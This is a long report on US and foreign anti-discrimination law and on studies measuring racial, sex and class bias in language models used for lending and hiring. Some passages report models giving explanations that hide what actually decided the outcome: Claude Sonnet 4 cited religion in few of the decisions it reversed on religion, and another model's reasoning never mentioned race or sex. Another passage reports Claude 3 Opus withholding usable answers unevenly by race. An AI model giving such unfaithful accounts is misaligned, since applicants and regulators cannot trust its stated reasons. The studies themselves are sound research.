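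The opinion of 9 June 2026 concerns hiring. The EEOC had asked whether its approach to disparate impact was constitutional, and the Office of Legal Counsel replied that it was not, because the doctrine is lawful only as a way to "smoke out" hidden intent. It kept the three steps but made each of them harder for applicants:

- **Causation:** the applicant must identify the specific practice and plausibly allege from the outset that it caused the gap.
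- **Business necessity:** the employer need only show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and high school graduation count as job-related by default, although a demand for a high school education was one of the conditions the Court struck down in *Griggs*.
- **Alternative:** the applicant must prove that another practice works just as well at no extra cost or burden. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer keeps its practice.

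The Justice Department's opinion on disparate impact binds only the EEOC, which requested it, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The opinion does not amend Title VII or bind courts (Sullivan & Cromwell, *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability*, 2026), so rejected applicants can sue as before. It also does not address age discrimination, which a separate statute covers. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would continue to enforce federal and state antidiscrimination protections in lending, employment and housing, according to Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026).

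As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether the Regulation B rule is valid. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington, D.C., to overturn it, and two more organisations filed a suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes the Massachusetts suit for the National Consumer Law Center, one of the groups representing the two organisations. No court seems to have adopted or rejected the June opinion as a whole, either.

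### Whether measuring gaps leads to race-based decisions

The opinion's central argument is that if an employer can be sued whenever groups pass at different rates, its safest course is to make the rates equal, and the easiest way to do that is to take race into account. *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* (Heriot, 2020) adds that it is hard to think of a job qualification without a disparate impact on some group, which would leave nearly all hiring open to challenge.

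The Office of Legal Counsel's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam, saw that white candidates had done better than others, and discarded the results for fear of a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination, because the department had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

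Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC until 2025, rejects the argument in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She replies that the law forbids only unjustified gaps and protects every group equally, so an employer with a job-related test has no need to favour anyone. Her example is a trucking company that used a test it could not show to be relevant and rejected qualified women because of it, many of whom had already done the work. She adds that the doctrine is one of the few legal reasons for an employer to find out whether its AI screener measures anything useful.

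Burrows is right about the statute, but an employer with a good test still has to pay to defend it, and equal pass rates would avoid that expense. But Title VII also forbids adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, and *Ricci* shows the risk of overreacting. An employer can instead narrow a gap by dropping a requirement that serves no purpose, which changes the rule for everyone.

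The harder dispute is whether dropping such a requirement could also count as discrimination. The Office holds that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer can safely remove a commute penalty because it predicts nothing, but may not be safe if it removes the penalty to raise the share of Black recruits. This is hard to reconcile with the third step of a claim, which the Office keeps, because that step expects an employer to adopt an alternative with a smaller gap, and an employer can hardly do so if it is afraid to measure the gap.

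Testing before deployment is easier to defend legally than what New Haven did. The city threw out the results of people who had already taken the exam, whereas a deployer that corrects a model using test files takes no result away from a real applicant. The same majority in *Ricci* accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

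Even so, some employers are measuring less. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that labour economists were seeing fewer new clients ask for broad audits. Consultants quoted in the article advise employers to keep collecting the data. They sell that service, but their reasoning holds up because the DOJ opinion doesn't protect employers from private or state lawsuits, and a later administration could reverse it.

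The Supreme Court has taken a case that bears on class as well as race. Montgomery County, Maryland, requires pupils from more affluent schools to score higher on a standardised test to enter the lottery for its selective middle schools. Parents argue that this neutral rule is meant to reduce the number of Asian American pupils, who are concentrated in those affluent schools, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026). Lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian Americans still made up a larger share of those admitted than of those who applied. The justices will decide whether the parents must show that Asian Americans did worse relative to their share of applicants. This question is narrow, and PRRAC (2026), a civil rights organisation, notes that such policies could survive even if the parents win, but it worries that the justices will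 go further.

### Where poverty stands

Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Fair Housing Act covers the same traits, plus disability and family status. Neither mentions income or class, and in 1973 the Supreme Court declined to give poverty the special constitutional protection that race has. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the exception, since it forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants because their income comes from public assistance. The 2026 rule left that ban in place. But the Act does not protect poor people as such, so a lender may still refuse someone whose income is too low for the loan.

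Some laws elsewhere go further:

| Law | Protection connected with class | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | Social origin, property, birth | EU bodies, and member states when they apply EU law |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Social origin, property, birth | States, usually only where another Convention right is involved |
| Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms | Social condition | Public bodies, employers, landlords and businesses |
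| French anti-discrimination law | Place of residence; economic vulnerability that is visible or known | Public bodies, employers and businesses |
| Britain's Equality Act 2010 | No protected characteristic; a duty to consider socio-economic disadvantage in strategic decisions | Public bodies in Scotland and Wales |

The two European charters have the broadest wording, but a rejected applicant can seldom rely on it against a private company. The EU directives that bind employers and lenders leave out social origin and property. The Convention is more useful against a benefits office, because the court in Strasbourg treats many welfare payments as possessions, and the ban on discrimination can apply to the right to possessions. Quebec's law is the most practical of the five for someone treated badly for being poor. Its courts have applied "social condition" to a landlord who turned away a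 tenant on welfare.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a model gives lower scores to applicants from poor postcodes, although nobody programmed it to. In the United States, a mortgage applicant could claim disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, and a job applicant under Title VII, if the penalty fell more heavily on one race and the lender or employer could not justify it. A car loan applicant would need a state law that allows the claim, or a court willing to reject the Bureau's rule. In the EU and Britain, all three applicants could claim indirect race discrimination.

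A person might not have to belong to a protected group to complain of discrimination against it. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case about an electricity company in Bulgaria that hung its meters six metres or more above the ground in a mostly Roma district and within reach elsewhere. The court held that a shopkeeper who was not Roma could complain, since she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours.

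All of these claims depend on a link between the postcodes and a protected group. If the poor districts have the same mix of protected groups as the rich ones, their residents have no claim in Britain or under the American statutes. In France they could object to the use of their address itself, and in Quebec they could argue that their address is a proxy for social condition.

A history of receiving benefits gets more protection, at least in lending. An American lender whose model penalises income from public assistance commits disparate treatment, so the end of the effects test does not weaken this protection. The lender may ask about benefits to find out how much income the applicant has and whether it will continue, but it may not count the benefits against the applicant. However, the statute refers to income that "derives" from public assistance, so a lender could argue that it does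 not cover payments that ended years ago.

An employer that uses an applicant's history of receiving benefits breaks no US federal rule about class. But it may violate the Americans with Disabilities Act if the payments were disability benefits, because the Act forbids unjustified criteria that tend to screen out disabled people. British law has a similar rule against unfavourable treatment for something that arises from a disability, if the employer knew or should have known of the disability. Neither law protects a person who claimed benefits only because the local factory closed, though Quebec's ban on discrimination based on social condition probably would.

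A video interview system that marks down cheap clothing is the hardest of the three to challenge. Under Title VII, an applicant would have to show that the penalty fell disproportionately on a protected group, and few could find data on the price of candidates' clothes. If the Office of Legal Counsel is right about business necessity, the employer would then need only a reasonable purpose, such as wanting staff to look presentable to clients. An applicant would face much the same problem of proof under Britain's Equality Act. The District of Columbia is an unusual exception because its Human Rights Act protects personal appearance, including style of dress, though it lets employers apply a uniform dress standard for a reasonable business purpose. French law covers both physical appearance and visible economic vulnerability, and a candidate there would have a good argument on either ground.

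### Class bias that no law forbids

A check before deployment should measure class bias even where it is legal. Penalizing an applicant for a cheap jacket may be legal in Texas but not in Washington, D.C., and an employer that recruits in both places will probably use one system. Signs of class also overlap with race and disability, so a penalty that looks harmless in test files can support a lawsuit once the system screens real applicants. Marking down a good warehouse worker for their clothes is also a bad hiring decision, even where it is legal.

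Some class signals are relevant to a decision, as income is to a large loan. The deployer should therefore have to state what each signal contributes to the decision and provide evidence for it. A candidate's cheap jacket would fail that test for warehouse work. For a job that involves meeting clients, the employer could publish a dress code and assess whether candidates meet it, without using a model to estimate what their clothes cost. The Montgomery County case is a reason to write these explanations in terms of the job or the loan, because an opponent may otherwise portray a correction for class as a covert attempt to change the racial balance.

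## Lending

A conventional credit score differs from a language model's assessment of a loan file, though people call both AI. A statistical program fitted to the records of past borrowers calculates the score from a fixed set of numbers, such as missed payments and outstanding debt. A general-purpose language model is not trained specifically to predict who repays, and the lender can put anything in its prompt, including a letter explaining a missed payment.

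Lenders have little reason to replace established credit models with language models, which usually do worse on tables of financial data, as Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) point out in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. A lender is more likely to have a language model extract information from documents and pass it to a conventional model. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) acknowledge that leaving the decision to a language model is not standard practice, but add that a model's summary or risk flag can still sway the loan officer who reads it.

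There are few good figures on how lenders use language models. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, cite an industry survey in which 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024. Of those, 63% relied on outside products for tasks such as sorting documents, underwriting and risk scoring. The survey covers AI in general, so it does not show how many lenders used language models. Experiments that ask a language model to approve or refuse a mortgage test a use that is probably still rare. They are still worth doing because a gap in approvals is easier to measure than the same bias in a summary, which could go unnoticed.

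### Changing the race on real loan files

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022, which American lenders had reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The researchers made six versions of each, combining two races (Black and white) with three credit scores (640, 715 and 790). They gave GPT-4 Turbo the applicant's income, debts, loan amount and race, among other details, and asked it whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to offer.

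GPT-4 Turbo approved 96% of the white applicants and 87% of the otherwise identical Black applicants, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. It also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants.

Because the experiment also varied the credit score, Bowen and colleagues could convert these gaps into credit-score points. A score 61 points higher raised the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points, so the racial gap of 8.5 percentage points was equivalent to about 120 credit-score points (8.5 / 4.3 × 61). The gap in interest rates was equivalent to about 30 points. GPT-4 Turbo approved nearly everyone, so the credit score had little effect on approvals. This partly explains why the first figure is so large, and the interest-rate figure is probably the better guide.

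The gaps were wider for applicants with weaker credit. At a score of 654, a Black applicant was 13.3 percentage points less likely to be approved, and the recommended interest rate was 47 basis points higher (5.88% instead of 5.41%). On a $334,000 loan, that adds about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

Bowen and colleagues repeated the experiment on seven other models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. All eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, but approvals varied widely. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 74% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, GPT-4 showed no significant gap, and Meta's two Llama 3 models approved almost everyone. Averaged across the models, the racial gap was equivalent to about 52 credit-score points for approvals and 24 for interest rates.

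In up to ten attempts, Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for nearly every white applicant but only 74% of Black applicants. The class-bias test in *SocioEval* counted refusals as unbiased, but if a bank's system failed to give a usable answer for a quarter of Black applicants and almost no one else, that would itself be unequal treatment.

A lender would not normally put race in the prompt, so Bowen and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo with proxies. When distinctively Black or white names replaced the stated race, the approval gap shrank to 1.3 percentage points and the rate gap to 10 basis points. When they instead compared the cities with the largest and smallest Black share of residents in each state, the rate gap was 6 basis points and the approval gap was not significant.

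To examine whether the model was pricing a real difference in risk, Bowen and colleagues used 1,000 loans for which they had the borrowers' true credit scores and repayment records. Without race in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo recommended similar rates for Black and white borrowers with similar finances. When the prompt disclosed race, it recommended rates 43 basis points higher for Black borrowers, even though they were not significantly more likely to fall behind on payments. The repayment comparison does not support the higher rates, but its margin of error allows a difference of several percentage points in either direction, and it covers only people whom lenders had approved.

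Bowen and colleagues added the line "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The approval gap disappeared, and the rate gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points, a cut of about 60%. Telling the model instead to comply with fair-lending laws removed about 70% of the approval gap but only 30% of the rate gap. The first instruction also lowered the rates recommended for white applicants by 11 basis points, so a lender that added it would have to recheck its pricing as well as its racial gaps. Bowen and colleagues tested both instructions only on GPT-4 Turbo and only with race stated, so it is unclear whether either would close the smaller gap that names produce.

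### Shifting a model's internal activity

Cook and Kazinnik suspect that such instructions hide bias without removing it, and they tried to correct it inside the model. They simulated 197 mortgage applicants with realistic finances and presented each once as white and once as Black. They asked five open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, what interest rate to offer each applicant.

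With a full financial profile, all five models offered Black applicants higher rates on average, by 5 to 32 basis points. In four of the models, the gap exceeded the 6.5 basis points that Popick found in real mortgage lending after accounting for borrowers' finances. The gap depended heavily on how much information the prompt gave. When the prompt gave only a credit score and race, the model Command R offered Black applicants rates 97 basis points lower, but with the full profile its rates for them were 23 basis points higher.

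A language model processes text in successive layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. A control vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model's answers in a chosen direction. Cook and Kazinnik built and used theirs in five steps:

1. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in race, such as "A Black man with good credit applied for a loan" and the same sentence about a white man.
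2. They ran both sentences through the model, recorded the activations at each layer and subtracted one set from the other. Since nothing else in the sentences differed, the result reflected the change of race.
3. They repeated this for many pairs and used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the main pattern that the differences shared. That pattern is the control vector.
4. While the model assessed a loan file, they added a multiple of the vector at each layer, so that adjusted activations = original activations + α × control vector. The sign of α sets the direction of the push and its size sets the strength.
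5. They tried values of α between −0.2 and 0.2 and kept the one that left the smallest average gap between Black and white applicants.

This reduced the gap by up to about 70%, and by 33% on average across models and prompts. When Mistral was given each applicant's race and full profile, its average gap fell from 14 to 3.9 basis points, and the number of applicants whose rate depended on race fell from 52 to 19 out of 197. The smaller Llama 3.1 model's gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.1 basis points.

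A lender could not simply copy this method. Cook and Kazinnik chose α using the same 197 applicants on whom they measured the improvement, so the method would probably work less well on new applicants. They also applied the vector to only one race's files. A lender doing the same would have to identify each applicant's race and process their file differently based on it, which looks very much like disparate treatment.

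Narrowing the gap between Black and white applicants' rates does not necessarily help Black applicants. In the larger Llama 3.1 model, the average gap fell from 32.4 to 9.5 basis points, but the adjustment was to the white applicants' files, so Black applicants' rates did not change and white applicants' rates presumably rose.

The experiment also does not show that a control vector is better than a one-line instruction, because Cook and Kazinnik report no test of such an instruction. Their complaint about masking could apply to their own method, because a control vector leaves the model's learned associations in place and counteracts them each time the model runs.

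### The same application in another neighbourhood

A mortgage application always includes the property's location, and Agarwal and colleagues tested whether details of the neighbourhood could change the outcome. They took real applications that lenders had denied in 2023, all from census tracts (small areas that the US census uses) with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. For each, they made a second version that placed the property in a mostly white tract with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. They kept the applicant's income, debts and loan the same.

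This gave them 8,373 pairs in California, Texas, New York, Georgia and Illinois. They ran both versions through four small open models with four different prompts, for 267,936 evaluations. With the basic prompt, three of the models denied the minority-neighbourhood versions noticeably more often, while Mistral had almost no gap. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of those versions and 34.0% of the versions set in white neighbourhoods. A version of Llama with extra training on financial material also had large gaps, so specialising a model in finance does not guarantee that it will be unbiased.

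This experiment provides limited evidence about hidden proxies. The prompt gave the neighbourhood's minority percentage on a line headed "Tract minority population", so the models did not have to infer anything about race from an address. They reacted to that stated figure, but the experiment doesn't show that they would react to a postcode. A lender could also simply delete the line.

The files also lacked a credit score, savings and employment history. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the models may therefore have given the neighbourhood more weight than they would in a complete application. Tract income could also differ slightly between the two versions, which might explain a little of the gap.

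Tripathy and Buckmann tested the same Llama model on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name sounded Black or white. They found no bias in the model's approvals. The applications included a credit score but not the neighbourhood's racial make-up. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of their different results, but a large gap in one does not mean the model will discriminate in every lending prompt.

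### Reasons for refusal

People who are refused a loan need to know why so they can decide what to do next. Someone with too much debt can pay some of it off before reapplying, and someone with a poor credit history can check the record for errors. An applicant given the wrong reason can spend months fixing something that was never the problem, and one given a vague reason has nothing to fix or dispute. Regulation B lost its effects test in 2026, but it still requires American lenders to state the specific, principal reasons for a refusal.

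Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked the models to choose from nine standard reasons whenever they denied an application. To separate the reasons from the decisions, they compared only pairs in which the model had denied both versions. The minority-neighbourhood version usually received more reasons. A test of approval rates alone would have missed this difference in Mistral, which had almost no gap in denials but gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions in New York and 2.56 for the white-neighbourhood versions.

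Some of the reasons had little or no basis in the file. Llama 3.1 cited collateral, the property's value as security for the loan, in 39.7% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood denials in New York and 25.4% of the matching ones, although the loan was the same share of the property's value in both versions. The finance-trained model cited credit history for 52.6% of the Black-neighbourhood versions in Georgia and 45.9% of the white-neighbourhood versions, but the prompt contained no credit history for any applicant.

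The widest gap was in the least useful reason, "Other". Mistral gave it in 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood denials in New York and 7.7% of the matching ones. That is an extreme case from only about 78 pairs, but Mistral had significant gaps in the same direction in 11 of the 15 combinations of state and ethnic group. Agarwal and colleagues think an unexplained "Other" comes close to breaking Regulation B's requirement.

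Agarwal and colleagues also compared the models' reasons with those the real lenders gave. The overlap was poor, and in three of the models it was often slightly worse for the minority-neighbourhood version. The extra reasons therefore came mostly from the models themselves. The exception may be "Other", which real lenders also use more often for applicants of colour, according to earlier research cited in their paper.

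A model may give a specific and plausible reason for a loan decision that was not the reason that determined it. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had models explain their loan decisions, then changed one detail of the file at a time. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved one version of an application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude discussed the same debt-to-income ratio in both explanations, but treated it as acceptable in the first and as a fatal problem in the second. Across all cases where changing the religion reversed Claude's decision, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its explanations.

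If a lender copied such an explanation into a refusal letter, the applicant would receive a clear reason supported by a correct figure, but that reason would not have decided the outcome. Neither the applicant nor a regulator could detect this from the letter, though the lender could detect it by running the application again with the applicant's religion changed.

### When an instruction to avoid bias works

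Bowen and colleagues closed the approval gap with one sentence, but Agarwal and colleagues tried three longer instructions and none worked consistently. This table shows how many percentage points more often, on average, each model denied the minority-neighbourhood version:

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 | Finance-trained Llama | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
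| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Follow fair-lending law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Act as a fair-lending examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The instructions also made some of the reasons worse. Without an instruction, the models gave "Other" as the reason significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group. When the prompt told them to follow fair-lending law, this rose to 35 combinations.

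One possible explanation is that models can more easily connect "use no bias" with a line that gives the applicant's race than with a statistic about the neighbourhood. This cannot be the whole explanation, because three of the four models still had clear gaps when one of Agarwal and colleagues' instructions specifically ruled out using the minority percentage.

The choice of model probably matters more. GPT-4 Turbo was a leading commercial model in early 2024, whereas Agarwal and colleagues used models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and such models tend to follow instructions less reliably. The same instruction to ignore the neighbourhood halved the gap in Llama 3.1 but slightly widened it in Qwen.

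Wording and placement may also have contributed. Bowen and colleagues put a short sentence directly before each question. Agarwal and colleagues put longer instructions in the system message, which comes before the user's request, and used a different chat format from the one the models were trained on. They acknowledge that this may have weakened the instructions. Legal language was also the less effective version in Bowen and colleagues' experiment. The effect of giving the model a role seems especially unpredictable. The examiner role widened the gap in three of the four models. In Cook and Kazinnik's most basic prompt, Mistral charged Black applicants 31 basis points more when told to act as a white loan officer and 37 less when told to act as a Black one.

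Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. The most useful first step would be running Agarwal and colleagues' files through GPT-4 Turbo with Bowen and colleagues' sentence. If the gap closed, neighbourhood data would not be the obstacle. If the gap closed only when the prompt gave the applicant's race instead of the neighbourhood figure, the likely cause would be the kind of information. Running the small models in their own chat formats, with the sentence before the question, would test the effect of the prompt. Adding credit scores would show how much of the original gap came from the thin files.

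A lender can remove the neighbourhood's racial make-up from its prompts without waiting for those results. Deleting a detail is more reliable than asking a model to ignore it, although the applicant's name and address may still reveal some of the same information.

### Newer models

No published lending experiment appears to cover the leading models of late 2026. In the closest one, Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. The biases they found were mostly in the opposite direction from those in the older models. Five of the seven approved women slightly more often than men, by 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from ethnic minorities up to 6 points more often. Results from older models may not apply to newer ones in hiring either, since *Can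 LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that the racial gap disappeared or reversed in models from 2024 onwards.

Differences in method, as well as the age of the models, may explain the change. Arcuschin and colleagues let their models reason before answering, whereas Bowen and colleagues allowed theirs to answer with only two numbers. Arcuschin and colleagues also searched only for biases that the models' explanations usually left out, so a model with no reported racial bias may still have had one that its explanations mentioned.

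Some of the newer models also responded to signs of class. Google's two Gemma 3 models and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved applicants 2.1 to 4.8 percentage points more often when the file indicated good English. The Gemma models also favoured a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. As with any sign of class, a lender would need evidence that tone predicts repayment before using it in loan decisions.

Equal approval rates don't prove that a model has stopped processing race. In Tripathy and Buckmann's preliminary results, Gemma 3 12B approved 27.27% of applicants with white-sounding names and 27.13% of those with Black-sounding names. Only 22 of the 1,500 pairs of applications received different decisions. But inside the model, the difference between the two versions grew from layer to layer, then almost vanished in the last one. When Tripathy and Buckmann magnified that difference and added it back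 to the middle layers, the model denied nearly all of the 32 white-named applicants it had previously approved. Differences between names of the same race had much less effect.

This result required multiplying the difference by as much as 40, so it does not show that race affects Gemma's ordinary decisions. But the model retains information about race that can change a decision under some conditions, so a lender that changes its prompt or fine-tunes the model should repeat its tests, even if the earlier version treated both groups equally.

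## Hiring

Long before language models existed, economists tested employers for discrimination by sending out invented résumés that differed only in a sign of the applicant's group, then counting the replies. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names (roughly 9.7% compared with 6.5%), according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, which adapts the method to models. For *Class Advantage, Commitment Penalty* (2016), Rivera and Tilcsik tested for class bias in the same way, sending résumés to 316 American law offices. The privileged applicants had the surname Cabot and interests such as polo and classical music, while the others had the surname Clark and signs of a modest background,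 such as a financial-aid award, NZ Herald reported. *Class and Gender in Hiring for Elite Jobs*, in Contexts, gives callback rates of 16% for privileged men and about 6% for women from modest backgrounds. Privileged women got no such advantage, apparently because lawyers suspected they were less committed to a demanding career.

### Early tests of models

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which match résumés to jobs. They added names to more than 500 public résumés and used the models to compare them with more than 500 job descriptions. The models favoured white names in 85.1% of tests and women's names in 11.1%.

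In *Auditing Large Language Models for Race & Gender Disparities*, Gaebler and colleagues (2024) had models rate applicants for teaching jobs in an American school district, and varied the signs of race and sex in the applications. They found moderate gaps, which modestly favoured women according to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026). An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés. According to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), the model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones.

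### Yes or no to one candidate

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026 with a yes-or-no question about a phone screen. Each model assessed the same 24,024 counterfactual pairs of candidates, one candidate at a time, for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States. In each pair, one candidate had a distinctively Black name and the other had a distinctively white name.

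GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2023 model tested, answered "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often for applicants with white names than for those with Black names. That is almost exactly the gap that Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) found when they sent more than 83,000 applications to large American employers. The 13 later models either had no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap in either test.

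The researchers suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then brought models closer to neutral. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test any training method, and the contrast between model generations depends on a single model from 2023.

Names can also affect a model's answers when the gap is zero, because changes that favor white names and changes that favor Black names cancel out. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only the white name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443, a difference of 510, or 2.12% of all pairs. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 871 and 904, so the gap was close to zero. But changing the name changed its answer in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4%, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. An individual applicant could therefore lose an interview because of a name, even though the two races lost nearly the same number overall.

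Language models can also introduce bias when they summarise résumés. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million summaries that four models wrote of résumés with different names. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the praise and criticism varied slightly with the name, mostly in the most extreme summaries. When a model then made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, its decisions were unstable in both directions and did not consistently disadvantage one group. An audit that compares only average selection rates could miss this instability.

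### Adding details about the employer

Real screening prompts usually contain more than a job title and an instruction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether the extra detail matters. They put names that signalled race and sex on real résumés from information technology workers and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

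The gaps were close to zero with a simple prompt. The researchers then added the company's name and location to the prompt, along with a description of its culture from its careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. When the prompt described Meta, gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

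Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés depended on the candidate's race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

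Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description caused the gap, but it stayed about the same after they deleted the phrases, so the cause is still unclear. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* also included the employer's name and location in its prompts, but its largest racial gap was about 3 points, so those two details may not be enough to produce the effect.

### Hiring women but paying them less

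The same résumé can produce opposite biases depending on what the model has to decide. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on 120 résumés, asking separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and how much to pay. Across all models, women were 14.46% more likely than men to be hired, and the models generally rated them as more qualified. Yet five of the seven models offered women lower pay on average. The difference was under three cents on the dollar across all industries, though it reached 11 cents for consulting jobs with one model and prompt.

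Keita and colleagues also found that language models estimated lower pay for women. They prepared 2,484 public résumés in male and female versions for each of six ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, estimated a salary once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male version, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

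However, the male and female versions differed in wording as well as in name. A woman might be "empathetic" and a "people manager", while a man was "decisive" and a "technical lead". To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues also paired male names, titles and pronouns with the female wording, and vice versa, for 300 of the résumés. The male-coded wording raised the salary in all eight combinations of four models and two roles, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four.

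GPT-4o mini favoured women's names by 1.85 points when it decided whom to interview, but its salary estimates were $899 higher for men in the ordinary recruiter role. The smaller experiment partly explains this apparent contradiction. The name, title and pronouns had no significant effect on the model's salary estimates, which were higher when the wording was male-coded. Removing names could therefore leave much of the pay gap in place if men and women describe themselves differently.

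Male names, titles and pronouns raised the pay estimates of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral in the ordinary recruiter role, so wording doesn't explain everything. Another possible explanation, which neither experiment tested, is that a question about hiring triggers a model's associations with discrimination, while a question about pay leads it to reproduce salary data in which women earn less.

### Résumés without names

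In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) found that recent models disadvantage minorities. They wrote neutral résumés without names for 100 real jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian. For example, one résumé might list Mandarin and a robotics club, and another Tamil and classical Indian dance.

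The experiment tested 18 models on two tasks. In one, the model compared an altered résumé with the neutral original and chose the better candidate, or declared a tie. In the other, it scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. Résumés with Chinese and Caucasian markers did best in both tasks, and those with Malay and Indian markers did worst. The average gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups was 6 to 7 percentage points.

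The direction of the sex bias depended on the task. When the models scored résumés separately, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. When they chose between two résumés, men still did better among Chinese and Caucasian candidates, but women did better among Malay and Indian ones.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the additions could be relevant to a job, since a robotics club, for example, suggests technical interest. They therefore ran a smaller test in which only the candidate's stated language differed. The version listing Chinese won most often in all four models tested, although none of the jobs required a particular language. There may still be a practical reason for this result, because about three quarters of Singapore's population is Chinese and Mandarin could be useful to almost any employer there.

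### Why the results disagree

In a further comparison from outside the United States, Hoffstedde and colleagues put 12 pairs of male and female names on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format and had five models score them. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. The difference was significant in every model except Llama 3.3 70B, and removing the names eliminated nearly all of it.

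| Experiment | Models | Task | Signal | Gap and direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes or no | Name | White names +2.1 points; men +1.9 points |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | Llama 3.1 8B | Yes or no | Name | Black names +3.0 points; women +0.8 points |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | GPT-5.4 mini | Yes or no | Name | No significant gap |
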